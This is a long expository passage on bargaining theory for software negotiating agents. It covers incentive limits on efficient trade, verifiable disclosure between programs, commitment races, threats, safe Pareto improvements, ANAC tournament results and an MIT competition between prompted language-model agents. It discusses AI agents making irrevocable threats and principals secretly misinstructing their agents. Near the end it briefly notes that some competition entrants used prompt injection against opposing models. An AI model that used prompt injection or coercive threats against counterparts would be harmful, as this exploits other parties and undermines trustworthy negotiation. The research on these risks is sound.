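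When the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the surplus from trade is too small to keep both sides honest under full efficiency. The buyer has the higher value half the time, by 1/3 on average, so full efficiency yields an expected surplus of 1/6. A buyer with value *v* then trades with probability *v*, the chance that the seller's value is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value could imitate this one and, each time it traded, gain more than this one by the difference in their values. To keep buyers honest, their expected gain must therefore rise with *v* at a rate equal to the probability of trading, which makes the gain at least *v*²/2. Averaged over all buyers, this is 1/6. By the same argument, the seller also needs 1/6, so keeping both sides honest requires a total expected gain of at least 1/3, twice the surplus that trade produces.

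The best procedure leaves out the least valuable trades. If the parties trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least *m*, the expected surplus falls to 1/6 − *m*²/2 + *m*³/3, but the gains needed to keep both parties honest fall faster, to (1 − *m*)³/3. Both amounts equal 9/64 when *m* = 1/4, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure yields a higher expected surplus in this case. The parties miss 44% of the worthwhile trades but still get about 84% of the efficient surplus, because the missed trades are the small ones.

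A simple protocol that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed in the same year can reach this limit. The buyer and seller name prices simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least the seller's. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and a seller with value *v* asks for 2*v*/3 + 1/4. If A values the slot at 0.8 and B at 0.6, A offers 0.617, B asks for 0.65, and they lose a trade worth 0.2. Each party's exaggeration was nonetheless a sensible gamble given what it knew.

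The theorem has exceptions. If both firms knew that A's value was above 0.5 and B's was below it, a fixed price of 0.5 would always work. An outside body could also pay the difference, which averages 1/6 per negotiation in the uniform case. The 84% figure applies only to uniform values and the best available procedure, so it doesn't predict how negotiators will do. Private information can also cause delay. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), language-model agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations but lost 21 to 34% of the possible surplus to delay.

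### Can software agents prove what they know?

Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that a party can claim any value and that nobody can check the claim. This assumption might not hold for software agents, since one program could let another inspect its records or code.

Sometimes the option to prove private values is enough to reveal them. A buyer that values the slot at 0.1 wants to prove it to bring the price down. Once such buyers offer proof, the seller can infer that a silent buyer probably values the slot above 0.1, so a buyer at 0.2 wants to prove its value too, and so on up the range. Economists call this unravelling. It can stop if proof is expensive, or if nobody can tell whether a silent party had any proof to offer.

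Unravelling can also stop because the proof also reveals other information. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example from Slantchev and Tarar, in which two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Suppose, for illustration, that fighting costs each side 0.1 and country 2 wins with probability 0.2 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong. A weak country 2 will accept a share of 0.1, but a strong one needs 0.5. If country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that country 2 is strong, it expects 0.75 from offering 0.1 and 0.5 from offering 0.5. It therefore offers 0.1, which a strong country 2 refuses, and they fight.

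Country 2 could let inspectors in to confirm its strength, but they would also discover its weak point, which country 1 could then attack. Proof would raise the offer only to 0.5, which is what a strong country 2 already expects from fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a related case, in which a party would rather keep the other side uninformed, for example because a fully informed counterpart would leave it no gain. In some equilibria, being able to disclose evidence makes such a party worse off.

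DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is to make disclosure conditional. Each party hands its decisions to a device that reads the other party's device before acting. If the other device is the expected one, the device discloses its own party's private facts and carries out an agreed plan. Otherwise it withholds the facts and punishes the other party. In the war example, the plan could give country 2 a share of 0.1 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong, and rule out any attack on the weak point. A strong country 2 would gain 0.1 compared with war, and country 1 would expect 0.775 instead of 0.75.

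They prove that, in equilibrium, such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure while the others punish it. Forges's similar 2013 theorem, for devices that cannot disclose facts, also required the outcomes to be incentive compatible. Verified disclosure removes that condition, and with it the obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite found. If A and B verify each other's values for the slot and trade halfway between them, a buyer with value *v* expects *v*²/4. An unverified buyer would need twice that to report its value honestly, but a verified buyer cannot lie and will take part for any positive gain. The firms then get the full 1/6.

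A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile. If each program instead checks how the other behaves, the checks may never end, because A's behaviour depends on B's and B's on A's. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend a solution by Oesterheld in which a program cooperates with a small probability ε without completing the usual checks. A shared random signal makes the programs do this together, so the chain of checks eventually ends. A cheat can exploit the skipped checks, but it can expect to gain at most (1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of it when ε is 0.01.

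All this requires facts that an agent can verify. Inspectors can count tanks, but a slot's worth to a firm depends on the firm's customers and plans, and the agent's code contains only the figure that the firm entered. A could enter a low figure before B's agent inspects the code. The inspection would then confirm what A's agent is trying to achieve, but A would still have an incentive to understate the slot's value.

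The parties must also be sure that the code they read is the code that runs, and that reading it doesn't reveal private information too early. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private data in separate modules, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. Neural networks make this harder because their commitments may be implicit in millions of parameters. Developers who do not coordinate may also build agents that cannot interpret one another. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither current AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough, and offer their result as an ideal standard.

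### Binding oneself

Even after full disclosure, the depot firms would have to choose between schedules. Schelling argued in 1956 that a party can gain at this stage by giving up some of its options. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) credits him with the idea that an irreversible commitment can work as a threat and benefit the party that makes it.

If A irrevocably programs its agent to refuse any schedule worse for A than S5, B's agent settles for 35, and A receives 190 instead of the 160 under Nash's solution. B could do the same with S2 and raise its payoff from 63 to 85. But if both firms do this before learning of the other's move, no schedule satisfies both agents.

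| | B stays flexible | B binds itself to S2 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | S4: 160, 63 | S2: 85, 85 |
| A binds itself to S5 | S5: 190, 35 | No agreement: 0, 0 |

(A's payoff comes first in each cell.)

This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Each firm wants to bind itself only if the other stays flexible. In two of the game's three equilibria, exactly one firm binds itself. In the third, both choose at random, with A binding itself 39% of the time and B 26%. Talks then fail in 10% of cases, and A expects 140 and B 52. Both would do better than this if neither could make commitments.

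Conditional commitments work well when the parties already agree on the outcome they want. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that a program can sustain cooperation by cooperating only with exact copies of itself. The same technique could support S2, S4 or S5 at the depot, so it doesn't help the firms choose among them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, see this as a general limit of such results, because the parties may have to agree on what would happen without a deal before they can settle on one outcome. In Chicken, they may disagree about that, since each may expect to win or claim to.

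### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that capable agents may rush to make commitments before they have thought carefully. He considers "consequentialists", agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible demand, however unfair, because giving in is now its best option. Other consequentialists foresee this and make the demand. An agent gains the advantage if the other learns of its commitment before making one, so each has a reason to commit early, when it knows least.

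The worst case is when two agents hastily make commitments that conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to fight anyone who bullies them, but one counts any demand beyond Nash's solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand beyond the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. At the depot, A would insist on S4 and B on S3. A would lose at least 140 and B at least 63, even though the difference between S3 and S4 is only 20 for A and 7 for B. Researchers call this kind of conflict normative disagreement, and it has also occurred between agents trained in simulated games.

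Critics doubt that a sensible agent would give in so predictably. It could refuse an unfair demand just often enough to make the demand unprofitable. If B considers S4 fair and A insists on S5, B can accept with a probability slightly below 160/190, or about 84%. A then expects slightly less than the 160 it would get by asking for S4. B expects about 29 instead of the 35 it would get by always accepting, but A has no reason to make the demand if it knows B's policy.

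That last condition matters most. A may have committed itself earlier because of a wrong guess about B, or may have avoided learning B's policy so that the policy couldn't influence it. In either case, the talks fail 16% of the time. The policy also depends on A and B sharing an idea of fairness. If B thinks S3 is fair and A sincerely thinks S4 is, B will refuse A's honest proposal more than one time in eight.

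Another objection is that such races would be rare. People rarely make devastating threats, partly because they have reputations to protect, and an agent that expects others to resist has little to gain from binding itself. Kokotajlo replies that software can commit more firmly than people can, by changing its code, and that reputation may matter less when the stakes are very high. A protocol could help by giving agents a fixed period in which to see each other's commitments and withdraw their own. But an agent that can bind itself outside the protocol keeps its advantage. No measurements bear on how often capable agents would race, and Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem was large.

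### Threats

A threat is a commitment to harm the other side unless it complies, usually while also harming oneself. Brams distinguishes compellent threats, which push the other side to act, from deterrent threats, which discourage it from acting. Refusing S3 leaves B with nothing, whereas a threat makes disagreement worse than that. Suppose A threatens to park its trucks across the gate for a month if the talks fail, at a cost of 10 to itself and 200 to B. Once the talks fail, A would rather not spend the 10, so under subgame-perfect equilibrium B can ignore the threat. If A's agent cannot back down, B has to take the threat seriously.

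Such a threat can benefit A even if A never carries it out. It moves the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (−10, −200), and Nash's rule then selects S5 instead of S4, since 200 × 235 is more than 170 × 263. In 1953 Nash added a stage in which both players choose threats before they make their demands. In his model the players know everything and always settle, so the threats affect only the division. With private information or clashing commitments, a player may have to carry out a threat.

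### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements as a way to make such failures less harmful without first deciding who should win. A safe Pareto improvement changes the game so that no party is ever worse off than it would have been in the original, however the agents would have played it, and at least one is sometimes better off. Recognizing such an improvement doesn't require predicting how the agents would play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) contrasts this with a choice between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving them $5 each, where the better option may depend on how they would play.

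At the depot, the two principals could let their agents play the binding game in the table, but sign a contract that the depot will run S4 if both agents bind themselves. Each principal would also instruct its agent to decide as if a double commitment still meant no agreement, worth 0 to both, so the agents would have no reason to act differently. The contract changes the payoffs only when both agents bind themselves, in which case A gets 160 and B gets 63 instead of nothing. If the agents choose at random as above, A's expected payoff rises from 140 to 157 and B's from 52 to 59.

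The argument assumes that agents treat games with the same structure alike. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) gives a formal version, in which players reach matching outcomes in two games if the games match move for move, apart from labels and the scale of each player's payoffs, and neither contains a move that is always worse than another. This is a reasonable assumption for programs that follow instructions.

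The idea grew out of surrogate goals, a defence against threats. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post. B's principal could make its agent treat deleting a worthless file as just as bad as a blocked gate. A can then threaten the file instead of the gate. If A carries out that threat, A is better off by 10 and B by 200 than if A had blocked the gate. But A will switch targets only if it believes that B's agent gives in as readily to threats against the file as to threats against the gate.

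Parties that play for themselves cannot pretend that a cheap crash is an expensive one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld handle this case with token games, in which each player writes a symbolic move on paper and the pair of moves determines what they then really do. The new payoffs must be a rescaled version of the old ones, so that every choice and every gamble keeps its rank. In their version of Chicken, each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5:

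| Moves | Original payoffs | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from a third move, in which player 2 concedes and the payoffs are 8 for player 1 and 0 for player 2. Player 2 would never concede in the original game, because swerving is always better for it, but no other outcome has a total as high as 8. If the tokens show player 1 daring and player 2 swerving, player 2 actually concedes and player 1 transfers 3 to it, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both tokens show "dare", the players draw lots between a real crash, with probability 5/12, and swerving together. Without the risk of a real crash, the players would dare more often.

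Rescaling limits what the players can achieve, because an efficient outcome has to keep its payoffs and a rescaling that leaves two of a player's payoffs unchanged leaves them all unchanged. Three of the four outcomes in the depot's binding game are efficient, so firms playing for themselves could not improve the game without payments. With payments they could, but only A would benefit. It would gain 2 if neither firm bound itself, 7 if only B did, and about 13 if both did.

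Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show how the players can gain by selling a security to an outsider. In a symmetric Chicken without the conceding move, the payoffs total −18 if both players dare and 6 otherwise. The players agree that if both tokens show "dare", they will avoid the real crash and instead pay 24, the amount it would have taken from their combined payoff, to whoever holds the security. Daring is as risky for them as before, but they keep the money from the sale. If each dares with probability 1/6, the buyer is gambling on a 1/36 chance of receiving 24, which is worth 2/3. Selling the security at that price raises the players' combined expected payoff from 5⅓ to 6. To keep the sale from affecting play, the players must make no other commitments beforehand, the buyer must stay out of the game, and the price must remain hidden until the game is over.

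DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé extended the idea to games between programs that read each other's code, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Each program keeps its original strategy but adds a renegotiation step. If the original strategies would clash and both programs contain the step, they move to an outcome that is better for both. The strongest construction guarantees each party at least what it would have got by accepting the other's demand, so when A demands S5 and B demands S2, A gets at least 85 and B at least 35.

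Verification is a serious difficulty in the version with instructed agents. Suppose A signs the depot contract but secretly tells its agent that a double commitment leads to S4. A's agent then always does better by binding itself. If B's agent keeps choosing at random, A's expected payoff rises to 182 and B's falls to 42, below the 52 B could expect without a contract. B can see which schedule the depot runs but not what A told its agent. Token games are easier to police because they rely on commitments that the parties can check afterward.

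Honest instructions do not remove the problem entirely, because a principal that expects failed bargaining to do less harm may choose a more aggressive strategy. B may foresee this and refuse to sign unless A can show that it would have demanded just as much without the contract, which is hard to prove. Commitments made too early could also rule out the contract. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports a February workshop on how AI companies might make safe Pareto improvements more likely. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, sets out plans to test models for behaviour that would rule out such improvements.

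The parties also have to agree on which improvement to adopt. At the depot, S4 is one possible fallback, but S5 and S2 are also better for both firms than nothing. A would prefer S5 and B would prefer S2. Sauerberg and Oesterheld treat this choice as a bargaining problem with the original game as the disagreement point, so two firms that cannot agree on a fallback are left with the game they started with. They generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Allowing payments made token-game improvements much more common and more valuable, but it also tended to make choosing between them harder, because the players could use payments to compete over the gain. Because the payoffs were random, these results are weak evidence of how often real negotiations have a suitable structure.

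## Tournaments between negotiating agents

Bargaining theory describes what rational players would do, but most negotiating programs use rules of thumb that their designers refine by trial. To compare such programs, researchers hold tournaments in which every agent bargains with every other, and rank the agents by their average results. Robert Axelrod made this method famous around 1980, when he invited people to submit programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. No bargaining strategy has won, or could win, under all conditions.

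### Why the best strategy depends on the opponent

Suppose each designer at the depot can build either a firm agent or a yielding one. As in the earlier binding game, A's firm agent insists on S5 and B's on S2, while yielding agents stay flexible. A therefore gets 190 if only its own agent is firm, 85 if only B's is, 160 if both yield and nothing if both are firm. In a tournament, however, each designer enters one program against many opponents. If a share *q* of the opponents is firm, A's firm agent averages 190(1 − *q*) and its yielding agent averages 160(1 − *q*) + 85*q*. Compared with yielding, firmness gains 30 against each yielding opponent and loses 85 against each firm one, so it does better on average only if *q* is below 30/115, or about 26%. If 10% of opponents are firm, the firm agent finishes ahead, averaging 171 to the yielding agent's 152.5. If half are firm, the yielding agent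 finishes ahead, averaging 122.5 to the firm agent's 95.

A more flexible agent could hold out at first and give way only if the opponent didn't. It would do well against both types. But it could run out of time against a copy of itself, and a rival designer who knew this strategy could build an agent that outlasts it.

No strategy, however refined, can do best against every possible opponent. One possible opponent accepts S6 if A's agent opens with it and otherwise refuses everything, and another does the same with S5. A's agent can make only one opening offer, so it cannot get the best available result against both. But nobody would enter such strange opponents in a tournament, so this argument doesn't rule out a strategy that does best against every opponent people actually build, and only evidence can settle whether one exists.

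### Families of strategies

The simplest strategies concede by the clock. A time-dependent agent has a target utility that falls as the deadline approaches:

*u*(*t*) = *u*<sub>min</sub> + (*u*<sub>max</sub> − *u*<sub>min</sub>)(1 − *t*<sup>1/*e*</sup>).

Here *t* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, *u*<sub>max</sub> is usually the value of the agent's favourite outcome, and *u*<sub>min</sub> is the least it will settle for. The agent proposes outcomes that meet its target and accepts any offer that does. The parameter *e* determines when it concedes. Halfway to the deadline, the target has fallen by 3% of the range between *u*<sub>max</sub> and *u*<sub>min</sub> if *e* = 0.2, 50% if *e* = 1 and 71% if *e* = 2. Researchers call an agent with *e* below 1 "Boulware", after a General Electric executive known for take-it-or-leave-it offers, and an agent with *e* above 1 a "conceder".

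Suppose that at the depot A's target falls from 200 to 0 and B's from 100 to 0, and each agent proposes the schedule closest to its target without going below it. If both use *e* = 1, they agree on S3 after 30% of the time. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also selects S3, because both agents have given up the same fraction of their best possible gain. If A uses *e* = 0.2 and B still uses 1, B concedes first, and they agree on S5 after 65% of the time. If both use 0.2, they agree on S3 again, but only after 79% of the time.

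Conceding late is therefore better for A against either opponent, as long as delay doesn't reduce its payoff and no message arrives after the deadline. Choosing *u*<sub>min</sub> is riskier. If A's agent never goes below 190 and B's never goes below 85, they are the two firm agents described above, and they fail to agree no matter when they concede.

Behaviour-dependent agents concede in response to the other side's concessions, much as tit-for-tat does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Such an agent has to estimate how much its opponent has conceded without seeing the opponent's utilities. If it uses its own gain as the estimate, it can concede too much. When B moves from S1 to S2, B's utility falls by 15 but A's rises by 85, so an agent for A that conceded as much as it gained would answer a small concession with a very large one. MiCRO avoids this problem by counting new offers, although a new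 offer can be a trivial concession.

Other strategies depend on a model of the opponent. The most common kind is a frequency model, which estimates preferences from how often the opponent proposes each option. If B's agent keeps asking for the early slot while varying everything else, the slot probably matters most to B. A's agent can then choose the offer B is likely to prefer from those equally good for A. Renting traces a widely used version to an agent from 2010 and cites a comparison by Baarslag and colleagues in which frequency models did better than more elaborate Bayesian ones.

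Few agents have tried to model the opponent's strategy as well as its preferences. One exception, AgentFO2, measures how much successive offers differ to estimate whether its opponent concedes based on elapsed time, proposes at random or follows another strategy. Another, MetaAgent, used a trained classifier to choose among agents from past tournaments, an early example of selecting strategies by algorithm.

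An agent also needs a rule for when to accept an offer. A common one is to accept any offer at least as good as its own next proposal. Near the deadline this can be too strict, because any deal above the reservation value is better than none. DreamTeam109Agent uses the opponent's past speed to estimate how many rounds remain, and if the current round is probably the last, it accepts any offer. This prevents impasses, but an opponent that learned of the rule could save its least generous offer for the end.

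### The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

Researchers have compared negotiating agents since 2010 in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). For many years it ran on GENIUS, a software platform on which agents by different designers can negotiate over the same scenarios. A scenario consists of several issues, the options for each issue, and a private utility function for each agent. In most years, the utility of a deal was a weighted sum of its scores on each issue. The agents met in round-robin tournaments with a deadline for each negotiation, and the organisers ranked them mainly by average utility.

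The organisers changed the rules of the main league to study different problems.

| Years | Main features |
|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | Two agents; no memory between sessions |
| 2013 | Two agents; memory allowed, but opponents anonymous |
| 2014 | No memory; around 10<sup>30</sup> possible deals, with preferences that are not weighted sums |
| 2015–2018 | Three agents; in 2017 and 2018, six repeats of each negotiation, with memory |
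| 2019–2020 | Two agents, each with incomplete knowledge of its own preferences |
| 2021–2022 | Two agents; memory allowed and opponents identified |

Winners from different years therefore solved different problems. Since 2017, ANAC has also had separate leagues for supply chains, the board game Diplomacy and negotiation with people, among others.

Small details of the rules affected what designers built. In 2021, the organisers wanted agents that learned from earlier sessions, but they reused scenarios and needed complicated storage rules to prevent cheating. Only two of the eight entries learned. In 2022, the organisers generated new scenarios at random and let agents save any data, and 11 of the 19 valid agents learned.

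Renting gives the most detailed analysis of the 2022 tournament. Each scenario had four to ten issues and roughly 200 to 10,000 possible deals. Each pair of agents negotiated 50 times in sequence, with a new scenario each time, then repeated the series with their utility functions swapped. A failed negotiation gave both sides 0, and a perfect deal was worth 1.

DreamTeam109Agent won the official tournament with an average of 0.7247, just ahead of ChargingBoul at 0.7238. Later, the designers of another agent, LuckyAgent2022, fixed its bugs, and Renting reran the tournament with more sessions. ChargingBoul now came first and DreamTeam109Agent third. A selection from the rerun shows how agents could go wrong in opposite ways:

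| Agent | Rank | Own utility | Opponents' utility | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 1 | 0.739 | 0.696 | 89% |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 3 | 0.721 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Agent007 | 8 | 0.660 | 0.851 | 99% |
| MiCROAgent | 10 | 0.640 | 0.515 | 71% |
| AgentFish | 16 | 0.590 | 0.911 | 99.7% |
| SmartAgent | 19 | 0.551 | 0.362 | 57% |

AgentFish almost always reached a deal but gave away most of the value, while SmartAgent gave away little but failed to reach a deal in more than 40% of its sessions. Across the tournament, 18.4% of sessions ended without a deal, which benefited neither side.

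The agents' ranking also depended on the measure used. The organisers awarded prizes for both an agent's own utility and the two sides' combined utility. Agent007 had the highest combined utility in the rerun, although it ranked eighth by its own utility.

Renting tested the value of memory by erasing each agent's stored data after every session. DreamTeam109Agent fell from third place to 17th. With memory allowed, the 11 learning agents averaged about 0.67 and the other eight about 0.62. But SmartAgent, which also learned, did better without its memory. AgentFO2 got worse as the rounds went on. As Renting notes, an agent that does much worse without its memory may have become dependent on it, so the comparison doesn't show that learning would improve every good strategy.

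The results also depended on the choice of scenarios. Renting sorted them by opposition, which measures how far the most even efficient deal falls short of giving both sides everything they want. In the third of scenarios with the least opposition, average utility was 0.81 and the agreement rate was 93%, compared with 0.47 and 68% in the third with the most. DreamTeam109Agent, the official winner, ranked first when opposition was high but seventh when it was low.

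The results for individual pairs are the most direct evidence on whether one strategy is best. Renting had each of the 19 agents bargain with all the others and with a copy of itself, 2,500 times per pairing. Eight agents scored highest against at least one opponent, but none did so against more than three. ProcrastinAgent scored a perfect 1.000 against AgentFish but only 0.085 against MiCROAgent. SmartAgent came last overall but scored highest against DreamTeam109Agent, with 0.921.

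To see how much the mix of entrants mattered, Renting also used the results to rank the agents in all 524,268 possible groups of two or more. Each agent belonged to about 262,000 groups and won at least some of them. ChargingBoul won around 179,000, or 68% of the groups it was in, while SmartAgent won 583. Skill carried over well from one group of opponents to another, but the overall winner was not the best choice for every group.

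### MiCRO and the test scenarios

MiCRO is a simple negotiating agent with no opponent model, no memory and no parameters to tune. It moves down its list of outcomes only as fast as its opponent makes new offers. In *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*, de Jonge (2022) used it to examine the two-party scenarios from ANAC's early years, which researchers still widely used as tests. According to Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues, MiCRO consistently outperformed top agents from several editions of ANAC. De Jonge intended it as a benchmark rather than a practical negotiator, and its success suggested that the scenarios were too simple to reward more complex strategies.

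MiCRO's record in open competition is mixed. It finished ninth of 19 in the official 2022 tournament, tenth in Renting's rerun, and second of 15 in 2023.

MiCRO looks much stronger if principals can choose their agents knowing the results. Renting imagined a game in which two principals each pick one of the 19 agents from 2022 to bargain for them. If one picks MiCRO, the other also does best by picking MiCRO, which earns 0.820, compared with 0.764 for the next best choice, ChargingBoul. A pair of MiCRO agents is therefore a Nash equilibrium. So is a pair of SuperAgents, but it earns each side only 0.767. A pair of ChargingBouls is not an equilibrium, because MiCRO scored 0.822 against ChargingBoul, slightly more than the 0.809 that ChargingBoul scored against a copy of itself.

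The two results are consistent because MiCRO does well against strong agents and badly against some weak ones. Against ProcrastinAgent, it averaged only 0.104, while SuperAgent got 0.547. An agent that matches concessions gains little against an opponent that makes too few. Such failures count as much in an ordinary tournament as successes against the leaders, but they don't matter when principals choose their agents, because no sensible principal would pick ProcrastinAgent to face MiCRO.

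Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended MiCRO to three parties. In their version, an agent makes a new offer only if each of the other two has made at least as many offers as it has. If it matched only the faster of the two, a pair of MiCRO agents could keep conceding to each other while a stubborn third agent waited for a favorable offer. The researchers also had to count an acceptance as a concession, because otherwise one agent could keep accepting an old offer that another kept refusing, and no agent would ever propose a new one.

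They tested this version on ten scenarios against the winners of ANAC 2015, 2017 and 2018. MiCRO had the highest average utility, 0.814, followed by AgreeableAgent2018 at 0.805, PonPoko at 0.796 and Atlas3 at 0.758. The gap between the first two may be due to chance. As in the two-party case, three MiCRO agents formed an equilibrium, and so did three PonPoko agents, which received lower utility.

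But MiCRO was the best choice against only four of the ten possible pairs of opponents. Against two AgreeableAgents, PonPoko earned 0.918 and MiCRO 0.861. Against one MiCRO and one PonPoko, a second MiCRO did worse than any of the other three agents would have.

MiCRO's results also depend on how a scenario lists its outcomes, because the strategy counts offers and ignores how much each one concedes. Suppose S6 came in four versions that differed only in which gate A's trucks used, a detail the firms hardly cared about. A opens and proposes the four versions one after another, conceding almost nothing, while B moves from S1 through S2 and S3 to S4. A then proposes S5, and B accepts it. With a single version of S6, the agents agreed on S3, so listing four versions halves B's payoff from 70 to 35.

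Many of the ANAC scenarios happen to avoid this problem. De Jonge called a scenario balanced if two MiCRO agents would reach a deal close to an ideal one, and found that many scenarios from 2012 and 2013 were balanced with Nash's solution as the ideal. Renting used the deal with the largest total utility as the ideal. Two MiCRO agents would come within 0.05 of that total in 80% of the scenarios from 2012 and 2013 and in 62% of those from 2022, and would reach it exactly in about a third of the 2022 scenarios. Nobody has explained why random generation produces so much balance, and real scenarios may be different.

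However, balance cannot fully explain MiCRO's performance. Renting expected MiCRO to benefit more than its rivals from balanced scenarios, but every agent did better in them, and the ranking hardly changed.

These results are consistent with the claim that no strategy is best everywhere. An equilibrium strategy is a best reply to itself, but it need not be a best reply to other strategies. In the two-party results, MiCRO had the highest score against only two of the 19 agents, itself and ChargingBoul. De Jonge has proved that MiCRO is optimal within a class of strategies called consistent, but only under certain conditions, which ANAC scenarios typically meet. An opponent that knows how MiCRO works can also exploit it, as A's agent did at the depot by repeating S4 once. MiCRO does show that an agent can compete with the best entrants in these scenarios without modelling its opponent. Anyone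 who claims that a new opponent model improves negotiation should therefore at least show that an agent using it beats MiCRO.

### Prompted agents in the MIT competition

ANAC agents exchange structured offers, but language-model agents bargain in ordinary sentences, so both their tone and their offers can affect the outcome. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which entrants wrote prompts instead of code to tell a language model how to negotiate. The tournament took place online in February 2025, according to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

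The competition attracted 278 participants, from beginners to experienced negotiators. All their agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers told the model to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation and to follow only the entrant's advice. Differences in results therefore came from the entrants' prompts.

In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. The 197 agents in the final round each negotiated a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a chair. The contracts covered several issues that the parties valued differently. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, for example once as landlord and once as tenant. This made 64,262 negotiations in the preliminary round and 115,836 in the final, or 180,098 in all.

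The organisers scored each agent on four measures:

- Value claimed: what the agent obtained for itself. In price negotiations, this was the improvement over a known outside offer. In contract negotiations, it was a number of points, up to 3,500.
- Value created: the two sides' points added together, for contracts only.
- Subjective value: the impression the agent left on its counterpart, measured with a standard questionnaire.
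- Efficiency: how few messages the agent needed to reach a deal.

If talks failed, an agent got nothing in a price negotiation and 500 points in a contract negotiation. On average, agents reached a deal in 75% of negotiations over the price of the table, 68% over the price of the chair, 69% over the employment contract and 63% over the rental contract.

To study negotiating style, Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness and empathy, and dominance meant firm advocacy of one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and these ratings agreed well with the model's.

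Warmer agents reached deals more often in all four tasks, while dominance had no detectable effect on agreement. The table below converts the researchers' estimates into the average difference in value claimed when a prompt scored 50 points higher on one trait and the same on the other.

| Task | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table price | +$6 | −$6 | +$0.50\* |
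| Chair price | +$3 | −$1\* | +$4 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | +10 points\* |

(An asterisk marks an effect that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.)

Warm agents tended to get slightly worse terms when they reached a deal, but they did better overall because they had fewer impasses, which scored far lower than deals. In the rental task, agents averaged about 1,900 points overall, which implies around 2,700 when they agreed, compared with 500 when they didn't. An agent that gave up 90 points in each deal would recover the loss by reaching about three more deals in every 100 negotiations.

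The evidence that dominance helps is weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal, but the effect was clear in only two of the four tasks. With failed talks included, dominance helped noticeably only in the chair negotiation.

Counterparts also rated warm agents higher, but mainly because warm agents reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in agreement, counterparts rated warm and cold agents almost the same.

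After the preliminary round, the organisers told participants how their agents had done, and many drew the opposite lesson. On average, the 157 people whose agents appeared in both rounds made them less warm and more dominant for the final.

Warmth and dominance together explained about 1% or less of the variation in value claimed between individual negotiations, although small effects can add up over hundreds of negotiations. The researchers didn't assign these styles at random. People who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways, which could explain part of the apparent benefit of warmth.

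The benefit of warmth also depends on the counterpart's willingness to walk away. All the agents were instructed that they could walk away, and the same small model decided when they did. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to put up with bad treatment.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two contrasting prompts. "The Art of the Deal" told its agent to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from this agent, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" told its agent to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. This agent did well at reaching deals, claiming and creating value, and leaving a good impression.

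The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by analysing its role and goals, judging how much each issue mattered and deciding when it would walk away. Its prompt used chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an agent with this kind of routine that also worked out its counterpart's likely priorities and kept its reasoning hidden. It earned more points in the contract negotiations than any other agent and left the second-best impression on its counterparts. Preparing this way is standard advice for human negotiators, but a program can follow it every time. Because the prompt combined many features, the result does not show how much the reasoning contributed.

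Some entrants also used prompt injection, writing messages that the opposing model follows as if they were instructions. Developers of negotiating agents will have to protect against it.

### What a ranking depends on

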